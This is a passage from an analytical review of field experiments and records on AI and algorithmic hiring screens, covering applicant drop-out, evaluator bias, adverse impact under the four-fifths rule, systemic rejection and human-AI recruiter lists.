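q × p₁ > (1 − q) × p₀

Suppose 30% of the stronger type and 20% of the weaker type would pass. The table compares two recruiters with the same bias, one of whom is much more erratic.

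| | Erratic recruiter | Consistent recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions that go to the stronger type | 45% | 20% |
| Recorded success rate, stronger type | 13.5% | 6% |
| Recorded success rate, weaker type | 11% | 16% |
| Type the model picks | Stronger | Weaker |
| Interview pass rate under the recruiter | 24.5% | 22% |
| Interview pass rate under the model | 30% | 20% |

The model removes the erratic recruiter's bias but makes the consistent recruiter's bias absolute. With these pass rates, the tipping point is 40%. If the data also recorded which candidates the recruiter interviewed, an engineer could compare pass rates among interviewees and would need far fewer interviews with the stronger type.

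A recruiter's inconsistency is in effect a form of accidental exploration, which Cowgill notes is much less efficient than the deliberate exploration in Li and colleagues' screen. In the trial, the model's advantage was largest among candidates whom recruiters rarely chose but had judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts.

Cowgill also found in the trial that the model's weights and its effects on hiring often had opposite signs. A model can mark down inexperienced candidates and still help them if human screeners mark them down more. Publishing a model's weights may therefore not reveal whom it harms.

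### Telling applicants that AI will judge them

Cowgill's model worked on résumés that applicants had already sent. When AI assesses an interview, applicants can react to it by withdrawing.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports an experiment with a real vacancy for a web developer in the United States. The researchers invited 726 applicants, 76% of them men, to type answers to five interview questions. They told a randomly chosen group that AI software would evaluate the answers and told the rest that a hiring team would, keeping everything else the same.

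With human evaluation, 52% of women and 60% of men finished. With AI evaluation, the completion rate was about 18 percentage points higher for women and 13 points lower for men. Women made up 29% of those who finished under AI evaluation and 22% under human evaluation, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The researchers found no sign that the quality of applicants changed.

Expectations of bias may explain the women's response. In a separate survey of 129 people in the US technology workforce, women were 12 points more likely to expect bias from a human team than from AI, while men expected about the same from both.

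The reported rates imply that the most important group in the sample was small. Only about 50 women received the invitation that mentioned AI, and about 35 of them finished.

### Asking applicants to record an interview

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, ran a larger trial with a different kind of interview. In 2024 they advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They told applicants they had passed the first stage and randomly assigned them a next step. Some only had to click a link to confirm their interest, and others had a live interview on Zoom. Most had to record audio or video answers to five questions with no interviewer present, and knew whether AI or the hiring team would evaluate them.

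| Next step | Applicants | Share who completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link | 667 | 85% |
| Live Zoom interview | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded audio, human evaluation | 653 | 44% |
| Recorded audio, AI evaluation | 643 | 42% |
| Recorded video, human evaluation | 598 | 39% |
| Recorded video, AI evaluation | 641 | 36% |

Across the four recorded formats, 40% of applicants finished the interview, 53% fewer than in the group that only had to click a link. Men and women were equally likely to click, but men were 5.1 percentage points more likely to finish a recorded interview. That works out to about 42% of men and 37% of women, an impact ratio of 0.88 before anyone was scored. There was no similar gap by race.

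The summary of this trial in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) is misleading in two respects. It presents the trial as evidence that an AI-evaluated interview cuts continuation by about 53%, particularly among women and the most qualified. The 53% combines interviews to be evaluated by AI with interviews to be evaluated by people, and the choice of evaluator made a difference of only about 3 points, which could be due to chance. The most qualified applicants also did not drop out at a clearly higher rate. Completion fell from 87% to 41% among applicants with a degree and from 92% to 44% among those with the top tenth of résumé scores, both close to the 45-point fall among all applicants.

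### Why the two trials disagree

The two papers make different comparisons, which explains most of the apparent conflict between them. The 2024 paper kept the interview the same and changed the evaluator. The 53% in the 2026 paper is the effect of having to record an interview instead of clicking a link. A woman could prefer an AI evaluator to a human one and still not want to record an interview.

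The two trials' results still differ on how much AI evaluation raises women's completion relative to men's. The 2026 trial also compared AI with human evaluation of the same recorded interviews, and AI evaluation lowered completion by about 1 point among women and 3 among men. Women's relative gain was therefore about 2 points (95% confidence interval roughly −6 to 10), compared with 30 points in the web-developer trial (roughly 12 to 49). Chance alone is unlikely to produce so large a difference.

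The trials differed in several ways. Applicants typed their answers in the web-developer trial and recorded spoken answers in the later one, so the burden of recording may have outweighed any concern about the evaluator. The earlier applicants also responded before ChatGPT existed, when fewer people had formed a view of AI. The later trial included content creators, 71% of whom were women, and women in that field may expect less bias from a hiring team than women in web development do. Neither trial can separate these explanations. The later estimate is the better guide to recorded interviews today because it is more recent and rests on far more women, but it is weak evidence about typed ones.

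Avery and colleagues ran a further experiment to investigate the drop-out, using 606 people who had suitable skills and said they would apply for the jobs. Half read an invitation to a recorded interview and half read an invitation to a live one. Those invited to a recorded interview thought that 35% of applicants had been invited, compared with 21% in the other group, and rated the process as less fair (6.6 against 7.8 out of 10). People who thought more applicants had been invited, or who rated the process as less fair, said they were less likely to take part. Discomfort with new technology did not clearly matter. An employer might therefore keep more applicants by inviting fewer people and telling them so.

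### Drop-out from a live AI interview

In some newer products, an AI agent interviews applicants and asks follow-up questions. Aka and colleagues studied one made by the recruitment platform micro1; two of the four authors are affiliated with the company. They required 25,536 applicants for a junior software job to take the interview. It took 30 to 40 minutes, and 75% of applicants never completed it.

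Here too, women dropped out more often than men, but only by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. If about 24% of women and 25% of men finished, women's share of the pool would fall only from 23% to 22%, even with about three-quarters of applicants dropping out.

Recorded characteristics such as sex, education, experience and résumé quality explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Motivation to find work may explain more. Five months later, 21% of those who had finished the interview but failed it listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who had never finished. People who complete a long interview may also have more spare time, which would put carers at a disadvantage, but the trial did not test this.

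The interview shifts much of the work of screening to applicants. Aka and colleagues estimate that it saved recruiters about 78 hours and took applicants about 4,170, or 53 hours for each hour saved.

Applicants sometimes choose AI interviewers over human ones. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran a trial with 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Of those offered a choice between a human interviewer and an AI voice agent, 78% chose the AI, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose it. These applicants had to do an interview either way, and the AI agent was available at any hour. In the other two trials, the alternative to an AI interview was often no interview.

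### Showing evaluators an AI score

Once applicants have finished, an employer can use AI to advise its evaluators or to replace them. Avery and colleagues tested AI advice in the second half of their 2024 paper. They recruited 507 technology workers, most with hiring experience, to rate real applicants from the web-developer trial. Each evaluator rated two men and two women from 0 to 100 and knew that the ratings would affect who was hired. The evaluators saw the interview answers and a short profile in one of three versions.

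| What evaluators saw | Men's average lead over women | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, no AI score | 2.9 points | Unlikely (p = 0.03) |
| No names, no AI score | Almost none | Yes (p = 0.92) |
| Names and AI score | 1.1 points | Yes (p = 0.61) |

The gap disappeared when evaluators could not see names, which suggests that they marked women down for being women. The AI tool gave women an average score of 32 and men 30. Only 8% of evaluators' ratings came within five points of the AI scores, so evaluators did not just copy them. The scores made the most difference to evaluators who believed that men were better at web development. These evaluators rated women 5.6 points lower than men without AI scores, and about half a point lower with them.

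The evidence that AI scores closed the gap is weaker than it appears in the table, because a significant gap in one condition and an insignificant one in another do not establish that the two gaps differ. Compared directly, the average gaps did not differ significantly (p = 0.22). They did differ significantly at the 90th percentile of ratings (p = 0.02), which matters more for hiring.

The researchers then combined both halves of the study in a simulation. With AI at both stages, women's share of applicants around the 90th percentile of ratings rose by 7.7 percentage points, or 160%, from about 5% to between 12% and 13%. This gain at the top came mainly from evaluators rating women differently, while the gain in the middle of the ratings came entirely from more women finishing the application. An employer with very few places would therefore increase women's share more by showing its evaluators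 the scores than by getting more women to finish applying.

### When AI replaces the evaluator

The 2026 trial compared how four professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool scored the same recorded interviews, 1,019 of which produced usable scores. The tool used only the transcripts, without voice, video or résumé. Its maker had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts.

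The tool scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men, while the recruiters scored them 0.11 lower. It scored Black, Hispanic and Native American or Pacific Islander applicants 0.19 higher than white and Asian applicants, while the recruiters scored them 0.14 lower. Avery and colleagues simulated shortlists of the top quarter of applicants by each method. They also report results for the top tenth, but so many applicants tied on the recruiters' scores that the recruiters' top tenth and top quarter were the same list.

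| Group | Women | Black, Hispanic and Native American or Pacific Islander applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who finished an interview | 41% | 32% |
| Top quarter, recruiters' scores | 37% | 30% |
| Top quarter, AI scores | 52% | 37% |
| Top quarter of all applicants, résumé score | 44% | 29% |

Women were about 44% of all applicants. A résumé screen without an interview would have kept their share of the shortlist the same. Recorded interviews with human evaluation would have lowered their share to 37%, because women dropped out more and scored lower. With AI evaluation, women's higher scores more than made up for their drop-out. But the AI shortlist gives men an impact ratio of about 0.65, well below the four-fifths threshold, so an employer could replace adverse impact on women with adverse impact on men.

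It is harder to say whether the tool or the recruiters judged women more accurately. Avery and colleagues checked the applicants' LinkedIn profiles after 12 months. Applicants with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 4 points for recruiters' scores. Neither score was a strong predictor. AI scores alone explained 2% of the variation, and when both scores were in the same model, the difference between them was only marginally significant.

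The recruiters may have done worse partly because they formed an early impression and stuck to it. Their scores for later answers correlated above 0.80 with their score for the first answer, compared with about 0.5 for the AI's scores. The recruiters' scores also drifted over the working day.

A new job is also an imperfect measure of ability, because other employers decide who gets one. The paper's estimates imply that, among people with an average AI score, about 46% of men and 40% of women found a new job or role. The tool may have overrated women slightly, other employers may have preferred men, or the gap may be due to chance.

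### When AI interviews and people decide

In the other trials, AI collected information and people made the decisions. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and used it, along with a standardised test, to decide whom to hire. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports 70,884 applications, 67,056 randomised applicants and 53,660 in the direct comparison. Some applicants refused the AI interview or had technical problems.

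Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by humans, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be there after 30 days. The last two figures imply that those who started were about as likely to stay as other new workers, although the article also reports that they were 6% more likely to. The hires were no less productive. Most professional recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would do no better than human ones.

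Jabarian and Henkel attribute the improvement to consistency. Human interviewers cover different topics, so interviews vary partly because of who conducts them. The AI agent kept to a more regular structure while still responding to each applicant, and its transcripts contained more information relevant to hiring. Inconsistency makes the evidence about each current applicant less reliable, although it can also give a model useful training data about neglected applicants, as in Cowgill's trial.

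In a survey about how they felt they had been treated, applicants reported gender discrimination half as often after AI interviews as after human ones. This does not establish that women got a larger share of the jobs, since applicants may not know why they were rejected, and recruiters made the decisions in both groups.

Aka and colleagues tested whether a report on an AI interview helps recruiters choose a better shortlist. Their first experiment used 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs, all of whom had finished the AI interview. Some recruiters saw only résumés and an automated résumé score, while others also saw the report, which rated each applicant's skills. The recruiters chose 140 finalists, and 108 of them attended an interview with a hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had chosen them. If no-shows count as failures, 29% of the finalists chosen without the report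 passed, compared with 46% of those chosen with it. The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 34. Each recruiter worked with only one kind of information, so differences in skill between recruiters could explain part of the gap.

The second experiment randomised 34,493 applicants before the interview, so its result includes the effects of drop-out. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. Nineteen finalists passed in the AI-interview group and 12 in the other, a difference of 20 percentage points. Because there were so few finalists, the confidence interval is wide, from about −3 to 43 points. The AI-interview group was also nearly three times as large, which gave recruiters more people to choose from. Aka and colleagues estimate that this could explain up to 4.5 points of the difference.

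The reports probably helped by checking claims on résumés. In the second experiment, about 21% of applicants who finished the interview got the AI's lowest rating in a required skill they had listed. An outside expert who read 60 transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether an applicant had a skill. Applicants who ranked much higher by interview than by résumé averaged 2.7 years of experience, compared with 5.6 years for those who ranked much lower. As in Cowgill's trial, better information helped people with less conventional records, but Aka and colleagues do not report whether it changed the number of women on the shortlist.

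### How a better screen can reduce the share of women hired

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for 50 jobs, and a quarter of each group is highly capable. The employer's résumé screen and an AI interview both treat men and women alike. Only half of the people hired through the résumé screen are highly capable, compared with 90% of those hired through the interview. If everyone finished the interview, women would get 20 jobs under either method.

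Now suppose 42% of men and 37% of women finish, as in the recorded-interview trial. Suppose also that highly capable women have more offers elsewhere, so only 30% of them finish. The pool then contains 63 highly capable men, 30 highly capable women, 189 other men and 118 other women.

| | Highly capable hires | Women hired if everyone finishes | Women hired after drop-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate screen | 25 | 20 | 17.7 |
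| More accurate screen | 45 | 20 | 16.4 |

An employer that replaces the résumé screen with the AI interview hires 20 more highly capable people, while women's share of the jobs falls from 40% to 33%. Among the applicants who remain, women are now 32% of the highly capable and 38% of the rest. A more accurate screen selects fewer of the rest, which makes the fall in women's share larger.

The employer might not notice that women's impact ratio violates the four-fifths rule. The ratio is 0.73 among everyone who applied, but 0.83, above the threshold, among those who finished the interview.

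The example depends on highly capable women dropping out more often than other women, which none of the trials tested. Avery and colleagues report drop-out by sex and by qualifications, but not by both. If highly capable women were as likely to finish as other women, 18.5 women would get jobs under either screen. A tool that scores women higher than men, like the one in the 2026 trial, could reverse the fall.

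### Which trials measured hires by group

Only Cowgill reports an effect on the hiring of women and racial minorities. The other trials' findings on sex or race come from earlier stages of the hiring process or from surveys.

| Trial | Last outcome measured | Findings by sex or race |
|---|---|---|
| Cowgill | Productivity after hiring | Hires |
| Avery and colleagues, 2024 | Evaluators' ratings | Completed applications, ratings and simulated shortlists |
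| Avery and colleagues, 2026 | New jobs with any employer | Completed interviews, scores and simulated shortlists |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Retention and productivity | Reported gender discrimination |
| Aka and colleagues | Final interview and new jobs with any employer | Drop-out |

The makeup of a shortlist doesn't reliably predict who gets hired, as the simulations of gender-balanced shortlists showed, but measuring the effect on hires directly requires a very large trial. An employer would need about 700 hires under each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 40% to 33% in the example. Aka and colleagues had 35 finalists in each group of their second experiment. Jabarian and Henkel's trial is probably the only one of the five large enough to detect such a change.

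## What records of screens in use show

Few of the field experiments were large enough to measure hires by race or sex. The records that employers and vendors keep during ordinary hiring cover far more people, but nobody assigned the screens at random, so something other than the screen may explain a gap between groups or a change in who gets hired. The results are mixed. A retail chain that introduced a personality test hired better workers without changing the racial mix of its hires. A widely used game-based screen had adverse impact on Black applicants in about one in ten of the positions researchers could check.

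### A job test at 1,363 stores

Autor and Scarborough studied a US retail chain that replaced paper application forms with computer kiosks between June 1999 and June 2000 (*Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, 2004; revised as *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, 2008). Applicants took a 100-item personality test at the kiosk. The store manager received a score with a colour: green for the top half of scores, yellow for the next quarter and red for the bottom quarter. Managers still interviewed applicants and decided whom to hire, but the company strongly discouraged them from hiring anyone with a red score, and fewer than 1% of hires had one.

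Because stores got their kiosks at different times, the researchers could compare stores that had just begun testing with stores that had not yet started. They had records of 33,924 hires, a quarter of whom had taken the test. Tested hires stayed about 22 days longer, or roughly 12%. Tenure is an incomplete measure of quality, but it mattered to this company. Half of its new workers left within about 99 days, and it had adopted the test to reduce turnover.

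Testing had no measurable effect on minority hiring, even though Black applicants scored on average 0.19 standard deviations lower on the test than white applicants, and Hispanic applicants 0.12 lower. After controls for store and date, each group's share of hires changed by less than half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. Tenure rose by 23 days among both Black and white hires and by 13 days among Hispanic hires, a difference that could also be due to chance.

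### Why a more accurate test need not hurt a lower-scoring group

Most earlier research compared hiring with a test to hiring by an imaginary employer who assumed that all groups were equally productive. Autor and Scarborough instead model a manager who already has beliefs about each group. The manager estimates an applicant's productivity from the average for the applicant's group, an impression from the interview and, once testing begins, the test score:

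estimate = (group average × 1/V + interview × 1/E + test × 1/T) ÷ (1/V + 1/E + 1/T)

The formula extends the earlier correction for noisy scores to two sources of information. V is again the variance of productivity within the group, while E and T are the variances of the interview's and the test's errors. Autor and Scarborough estimate V, E and T at 0.29, 0.45 and 0.71 for the retailer. Without the test, the group average therefore gets 61% of the weight and the interview 39%. With the test, the group average gets 49%, the interview 31% and the test 20%, so managers rely less on the applicant's group and more on information about the individual.

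If managers already estimated the group's average correctly, the test doesn't lower their estimate and only helps them find the better applicants within the group. If they had overrated the group, an accurate test lowers their estimate, and they hire fewer of its members. The table applies the estimates above to two equally large groups whose average productivity differs by 0.19, with managers hiring 9% of applicants.

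| Managers' judgement before the test | Minority share of hires, interview only | Minority share of hires, interview and test |
|---|---|---|
| They took the gap fully into account | 26% | 29% |
| Their interviews hid the gap by overrating the minority | 50% | 46% |

Autor and Scarborough simulated six combinations of biased and unbiased interviews and tests to find out which situation the retailer was in. In the only simulation that closely matched the records, neither the interview nor the test was biased, and white applicants were more productive on average. If interviews had favoured minorities, testing should have reduced Black hiring and raised Black hires' tenure by about six days more than white hires', but neither happened.

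This conclusion depends on tenure being a fair measure of productivity. Before testing began, Black hires stayed about 45 days less than white hires, but people also leave because of poor treatment, awkward shifts or a long commute. Autor and Scarborough acknowledge that if their measure is racially biased, their findings show only that the test was no more biased than the managers. In the best-fitting version of the model, the managers already rated Black applicants lower because of their group's average. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and a test that leaves minority hiring unchanged leaves the effects of that discrimination largely in place.

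The result may not carry over to tests with larger racial gaps in scores. In De Corte and colleagues' example, White applicants outscored Black applicants on the cognitive test by one standard deviation, five times the gap on the retailer's test. Such a test would lower managers' estimates of Black applicants unless the managers were already correspondingly pessimistic. The retailer also kept no record of who applied before the kiosks arrived, so the researchers had to assume that the racial mix of each store's applicants stayed about the same.

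### Managers who overrule the test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015, published in revised form in 2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers were free to ignore the rating. After controls, workers hired once a site had adopted the test stayed about 25% longer than earlier hires.

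The researchers then measured how often each of 445 managers overruled the test. They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while leaving a higher-rated applicant unhired, and divided the total by the largest number possible for that applicant pool. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. The manager has chosen the yellow applicant over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have made six, so the exception rate is 33%. The average rate was 22%.

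Managers who made more exceptions to the test hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same site with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6% shorter tenure. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exception rates would cut tenure by roughly 15%.

To check whether managers who made exceptions had good reasons that the test missed, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later. Green and yellow applicants passed over for a red one later stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red hire. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. Managers also did not seem to be trading tenure for productivity. At six firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers.

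The records show hires but not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. The results held when the researchers used only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes declined offers a less likely explanation. The jobs were also simple and solitary, and a manager's judgement may be more useful in hiring for complex work.

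Hoffman and colleagues do not report how exceptions affected hiring by race or sex. They model any aim other than productivity as bias, so a manager who overruled the test to hire more women would count as biased, just like one who favoured friends. The findings are therefore a reason for caution about unplanned exceptions more than about diversity goals. In theory, an employer that wants more women gives up the least productivity by hiring the highest-scoring women, and managers making exceptions one at a time may not choose them.

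### Adverse impact at single positions

The largest study of a screen in use covers 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics screened all the applicants with its games. The company gave the records to Bommasani and colleagues under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not block their findings.

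When the researchers pooled all the positions, the screen appeared to pass the four-fifths rule. Among applicants who reported their race, it recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the pooled impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90. Pymetrics' own researchers had published a similar result in 2023.

A pooled ratio can hide a large gap at a single job, even if no other job favours the group that loses out. In this example, one screen serves two jobs.

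| | Black applicants | Passed | White applicants | Passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 800 | 560 (70%) | 400 | 280 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Data analysis | 200 | 60 (30%) | 600 | 300 (50%) | 0.60 (Black) |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,000 | 620 (62%) | 1,000 | 580 (58%) | 0.94 (white) |

The data-analysis job clearly fails the four-fifths rule, and the gap is too large to be chance (z is about 4.9). In the pooled figures, Black applicants have the higher selection rate because most of them applied for the job that is easier to get. Pooling can also create a gap that doesn't exist in any individual job. If the screen passed 30% of both groups for data analysis, the pooled rates would be 62% for Black applicants and 46% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.74 for white applicants.

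Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately. They left out positions where fewer than 30 people had reported their race. Testing hundreds of positions would flag some by chance, so they also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%.

| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of positions tested | Share of the group's applications that went to them | Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one |
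|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 10.6% | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Asian | 47 | 5.3% | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Hispanic | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| White | 4 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Women | 17 | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Men | 1 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, not of all 1,746. Without the correction for chance, the figure would be 17.6%. The affected positions received a much larger share of Black applicants' applications, probably partly because a gap is easier to detect statistically when a position has many applicants.

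If Black applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have passed, or 7.5% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 29,320 more would have passed. Black applicants sent 26% of their applications to positions where the system discriminated against their group, which Stanford HAI mistakenly reports as 26% of applicants. The researchers point out that adverse impact does not by itself establish unlawful discrimination.

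After the correction, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions had adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Averaging over all the positions in an occupation hid the adverse impact in almost every occupation. The averages for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

The figures are higher still for race and sex combined. About 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on their group. Part of this increase occurs simply because splitting each race by sex creates more groups. Each group is compared with the one that has the highest selection rate, and that rate tends to be higher when there are more groups.

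### How the screen could pass an audit

Pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from each model before an employer uses it. In 2021, Christo Wilson, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues, including some pymetrics researchers, published an audit that the company had paid for. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the audit supported the company's claim, finding that pymetrics had trained the seven inspected models under constraints to avoid adverse impact.

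Both studies can be right, because a constraint in training limits the gap among the people in the vendor's test data. People who later apply for a particular job may play the games differently, and the gap can return. Seven models are also a small sample from a vendor with more than 500. An employer that wants to know how a screen treats its applicants needs to check selection rates for each job once the screen is in use. However, official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to let vendors pool results across jobs and employers.

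The extent of adverse impact is uncertain because most applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the people affected, since they could not test many positions. The percentages could also be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't. Many applicants were in other countries, where the US four-fifths rule has no legal force, and London was the most common city.

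The records also end at the screen's recommendation, so they do not show whom the employers interviewed or hired, or what recruiters would have done without the screen. A screen with adverse impact at one position in ten might treat Black applicants better or worse than the recruiters it replaced. Cowgill's experiment could answer that question for one company because it compared a model's choices with those of human screeners.

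### Rejection from every position

Because pymetrics gave each applicant a single identity across employers, Bommasani and colleagues could also measure systemic rejection, which theorists of algorithmic monoculture had only predicted. They compared how often it happened with how often it would happen if each position's decision were independent of the others. For someone who applies to k positions with selection rates s₁ to sₖ, the independent chance of rejection from all of them is

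(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

In the records, 10% of people who applied to four positions received no recommendation from pymetrics, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8% and decisions were independent, only about 3% of people would be rejected from all four positions and 0.02% from all ten. The researchers used the actual rejection rate at each position and found that, for every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. The result for four applications is much more secure than the result for ten, because 35,712 people made exactly four applications and only 522 made exactly ten, so the 4% represents about 20 people.

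An applicant's outcomes at different employers were linked partly because pymetrics reused game results. If someone did badly in the games, those results would also be used at the next employer, whose model could give similar weight to the same traits. In 42 cases, different employers used exactly the same model, though few people applied to more than one of those employers.

The independence benchmark is useful, but even a good hiring market would have more systemic rejection than it predicts, because applicants differ in ability. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and have an 80% chance of passing any screen, while the other half have a 20% chance. Each employer uses a different screen, and their errors are unrelated. Half of all applications pass, so the benchmark rate of rejection by all four employers an applicant tries is 6%. The actual rate would be 21%, and nearly all of those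 rejected would be weaker applicants. Real differences in ability can therefore produce the same pattern as a shared screen, and the records contain no measure of ability that could distinguish the two.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used data from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters. Between October 2019 and April 2021, Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs to 108 large US companies. About a quarter led to a callback. Systemic rejection in these data was close to what independent decisions would produce. Among applicants with four applications, for example, 28.9% got no callback, compared with an expected 33.3%.

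The comparison is too weak to establish that concentration among hiring vendors matters, though Stanford HAI takes the contrast as a sign that it does. Kline and colleagues wrote their fictitious applicants' résumés to be about equally appealing. They generally did not send the same résumé to several employers, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat résumés as one person's if they matched on name and a few other characteristics. Under those conditions, an applicant's outcomes at different employers would be nearly independent whether people or software did the screening. Some of the 108 companies probably also used algorithms.

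### How many applications would be enough

People might also face systemic rejection because they apply for the wrong jobs. Bommasani and colleagues could test this because a pymetrics model always produces the same recommendation from the same game results. They asked the company to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through all its usable models, which produced results for 939 people and 495 models. Each person received a recommendation from at least 52 models.

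Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they listed the models used for the jobs that person had applied for, then added every model that had assessed anyone else screened by one of those models. This expanded the average list from 1.2 models to 145. They then drew models at random from each list. It took 25 models to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

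Among actual applicants, 84% applied to only one pymetrics position. Passing the screen would only put them in front of a recruiter, so they would need more applications to be confident of an interview than to be confident of passing. The simulation does not show whether the extra jobs would have suited them or been within reach of their homes.

### Human, AI and combined lists in Denmark

Records from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, include lists of candidates chosen by recruiters and lists chosen by an AI system, whereas the pymetrics records contain nothing about how recruiters would have chosen. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compares the two sets of lists for the same kinds of vacancy. Kaya works for Jobindex.

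Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contact 15 to 25 people about each vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, whom they can examine or skip. The search results hide names, photographs and sex. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025, inferring sex from first names where candidates had not stated it.

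The measure is women's selection rate divided by men's, so a ratio below 1 means women are under-represented. The comparison uses as many top candidates from the AI list as the recruiter contacted.

| List of candidates | Vacancies | Ratio of women's chance to men's |
|---|---|---|
| Top AI recommendations | 58,765 | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI list | 21,695 | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who examined the AI list | 37,070 | 0.85 |
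| – of whom, chosen from the AI list | 37,070 | 0.79 |
| – of whom, found by the recruiter afterwards | 37,070 | 0.88 |

Women were least well represented among the AI system's top recommendations. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the system may have learned from data from a period when recruiters could see names and photographs. Recruiters chose a more gender-balanced group from the AI list than its top recommendations, and those who examined the list found an even more balanced group in their own searches.

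The researchers conclude that recruiters and AI together produce fairer lists than either alone. The comparison with AI alone is fairly convincing, because the recruiters' lists were fairer than the AI's top-ranked candidates for the same vacancies. The comparison with recruiters alone is much weaker, because recruiters chose whether to look at the AI list for each vacancy, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed. The vacancies in the two groups may therefore have differed from the start.

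The AI's recommendations suggest that the vacancies where recruiters examined its list differed from those where they skipped it. The ratio for its top candidates was 0.71 where recruiters examined the list, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it, a difference of 0.03 before any recruiter made a choice. The ratios for contacted candidates differed by only 0.04 (the paper gives 0.063 in one place, but its averages of 0.854 and 0.813 are 0.041 apart). Most of the apparent benefit of combining recruiters and AI could therefore come from the kinds of vacancy involved. Randomly assigning vacancies to the two procedures would settle the question.

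The overall ratios also compare each list with every CV in the database rather than with the people qualified for the job. Many vacancies for electricians, who are mostly men, would lower the ratio even if recruiters treated men and women alike. When Kaya and Bogers compared candidates within job categories, women were still under-represented in 85% of the 87 categories. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 for childcare, even though most of the childcare CVs were women's. Women were over-represented in the category for executives and board members, where the ratio was 1.39.

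Jobindex records whether candidates responded positively when contacted, but it doesn't know whom the employers hired. More balanced lists got very slightly more positive responses, so there is no sign that balance made candidates less interested, though interest doesn't measure ability.

### From hires to the make-up of a workforce

None of these studies follows the make-up of a firm's whole workforce after it adopts a screen, and research that does so across many firms appears to be scarce. Autor and Scarborough come closest, comparing the people each store hired before and after testing. De Stefano, Hurlin and colleagues use more than 30,000 applications from 2020 to 2022 to compare similar jobs that a large retailer in France filled with and without AI support, but this is also a study of hiring at one company.

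Studies of AI and workforces usually look at all kinds of AI investment together. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, found that firms investing in AI moved towards more educated staff, with more junior employees and fewer middle managers. These changes probably reflect the work the firms needed done more than how they screened applicants, and they concern education and rank, not race or sex.

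A group whose members leave sooner makes up a smaller share of staff than of hires. At the US retailer, Black workers made up 18.5% of hires but stayed 140 days on average, compared with 184 days for white workers. At those averages, they would make up only about 15% of staff at any time. Testing added about the same number of days to both groups' tenure, which is a larger proportional gain for Black workers. That gain would raise their share of staff by about half a percentage point even if their share of hires stayed the same.

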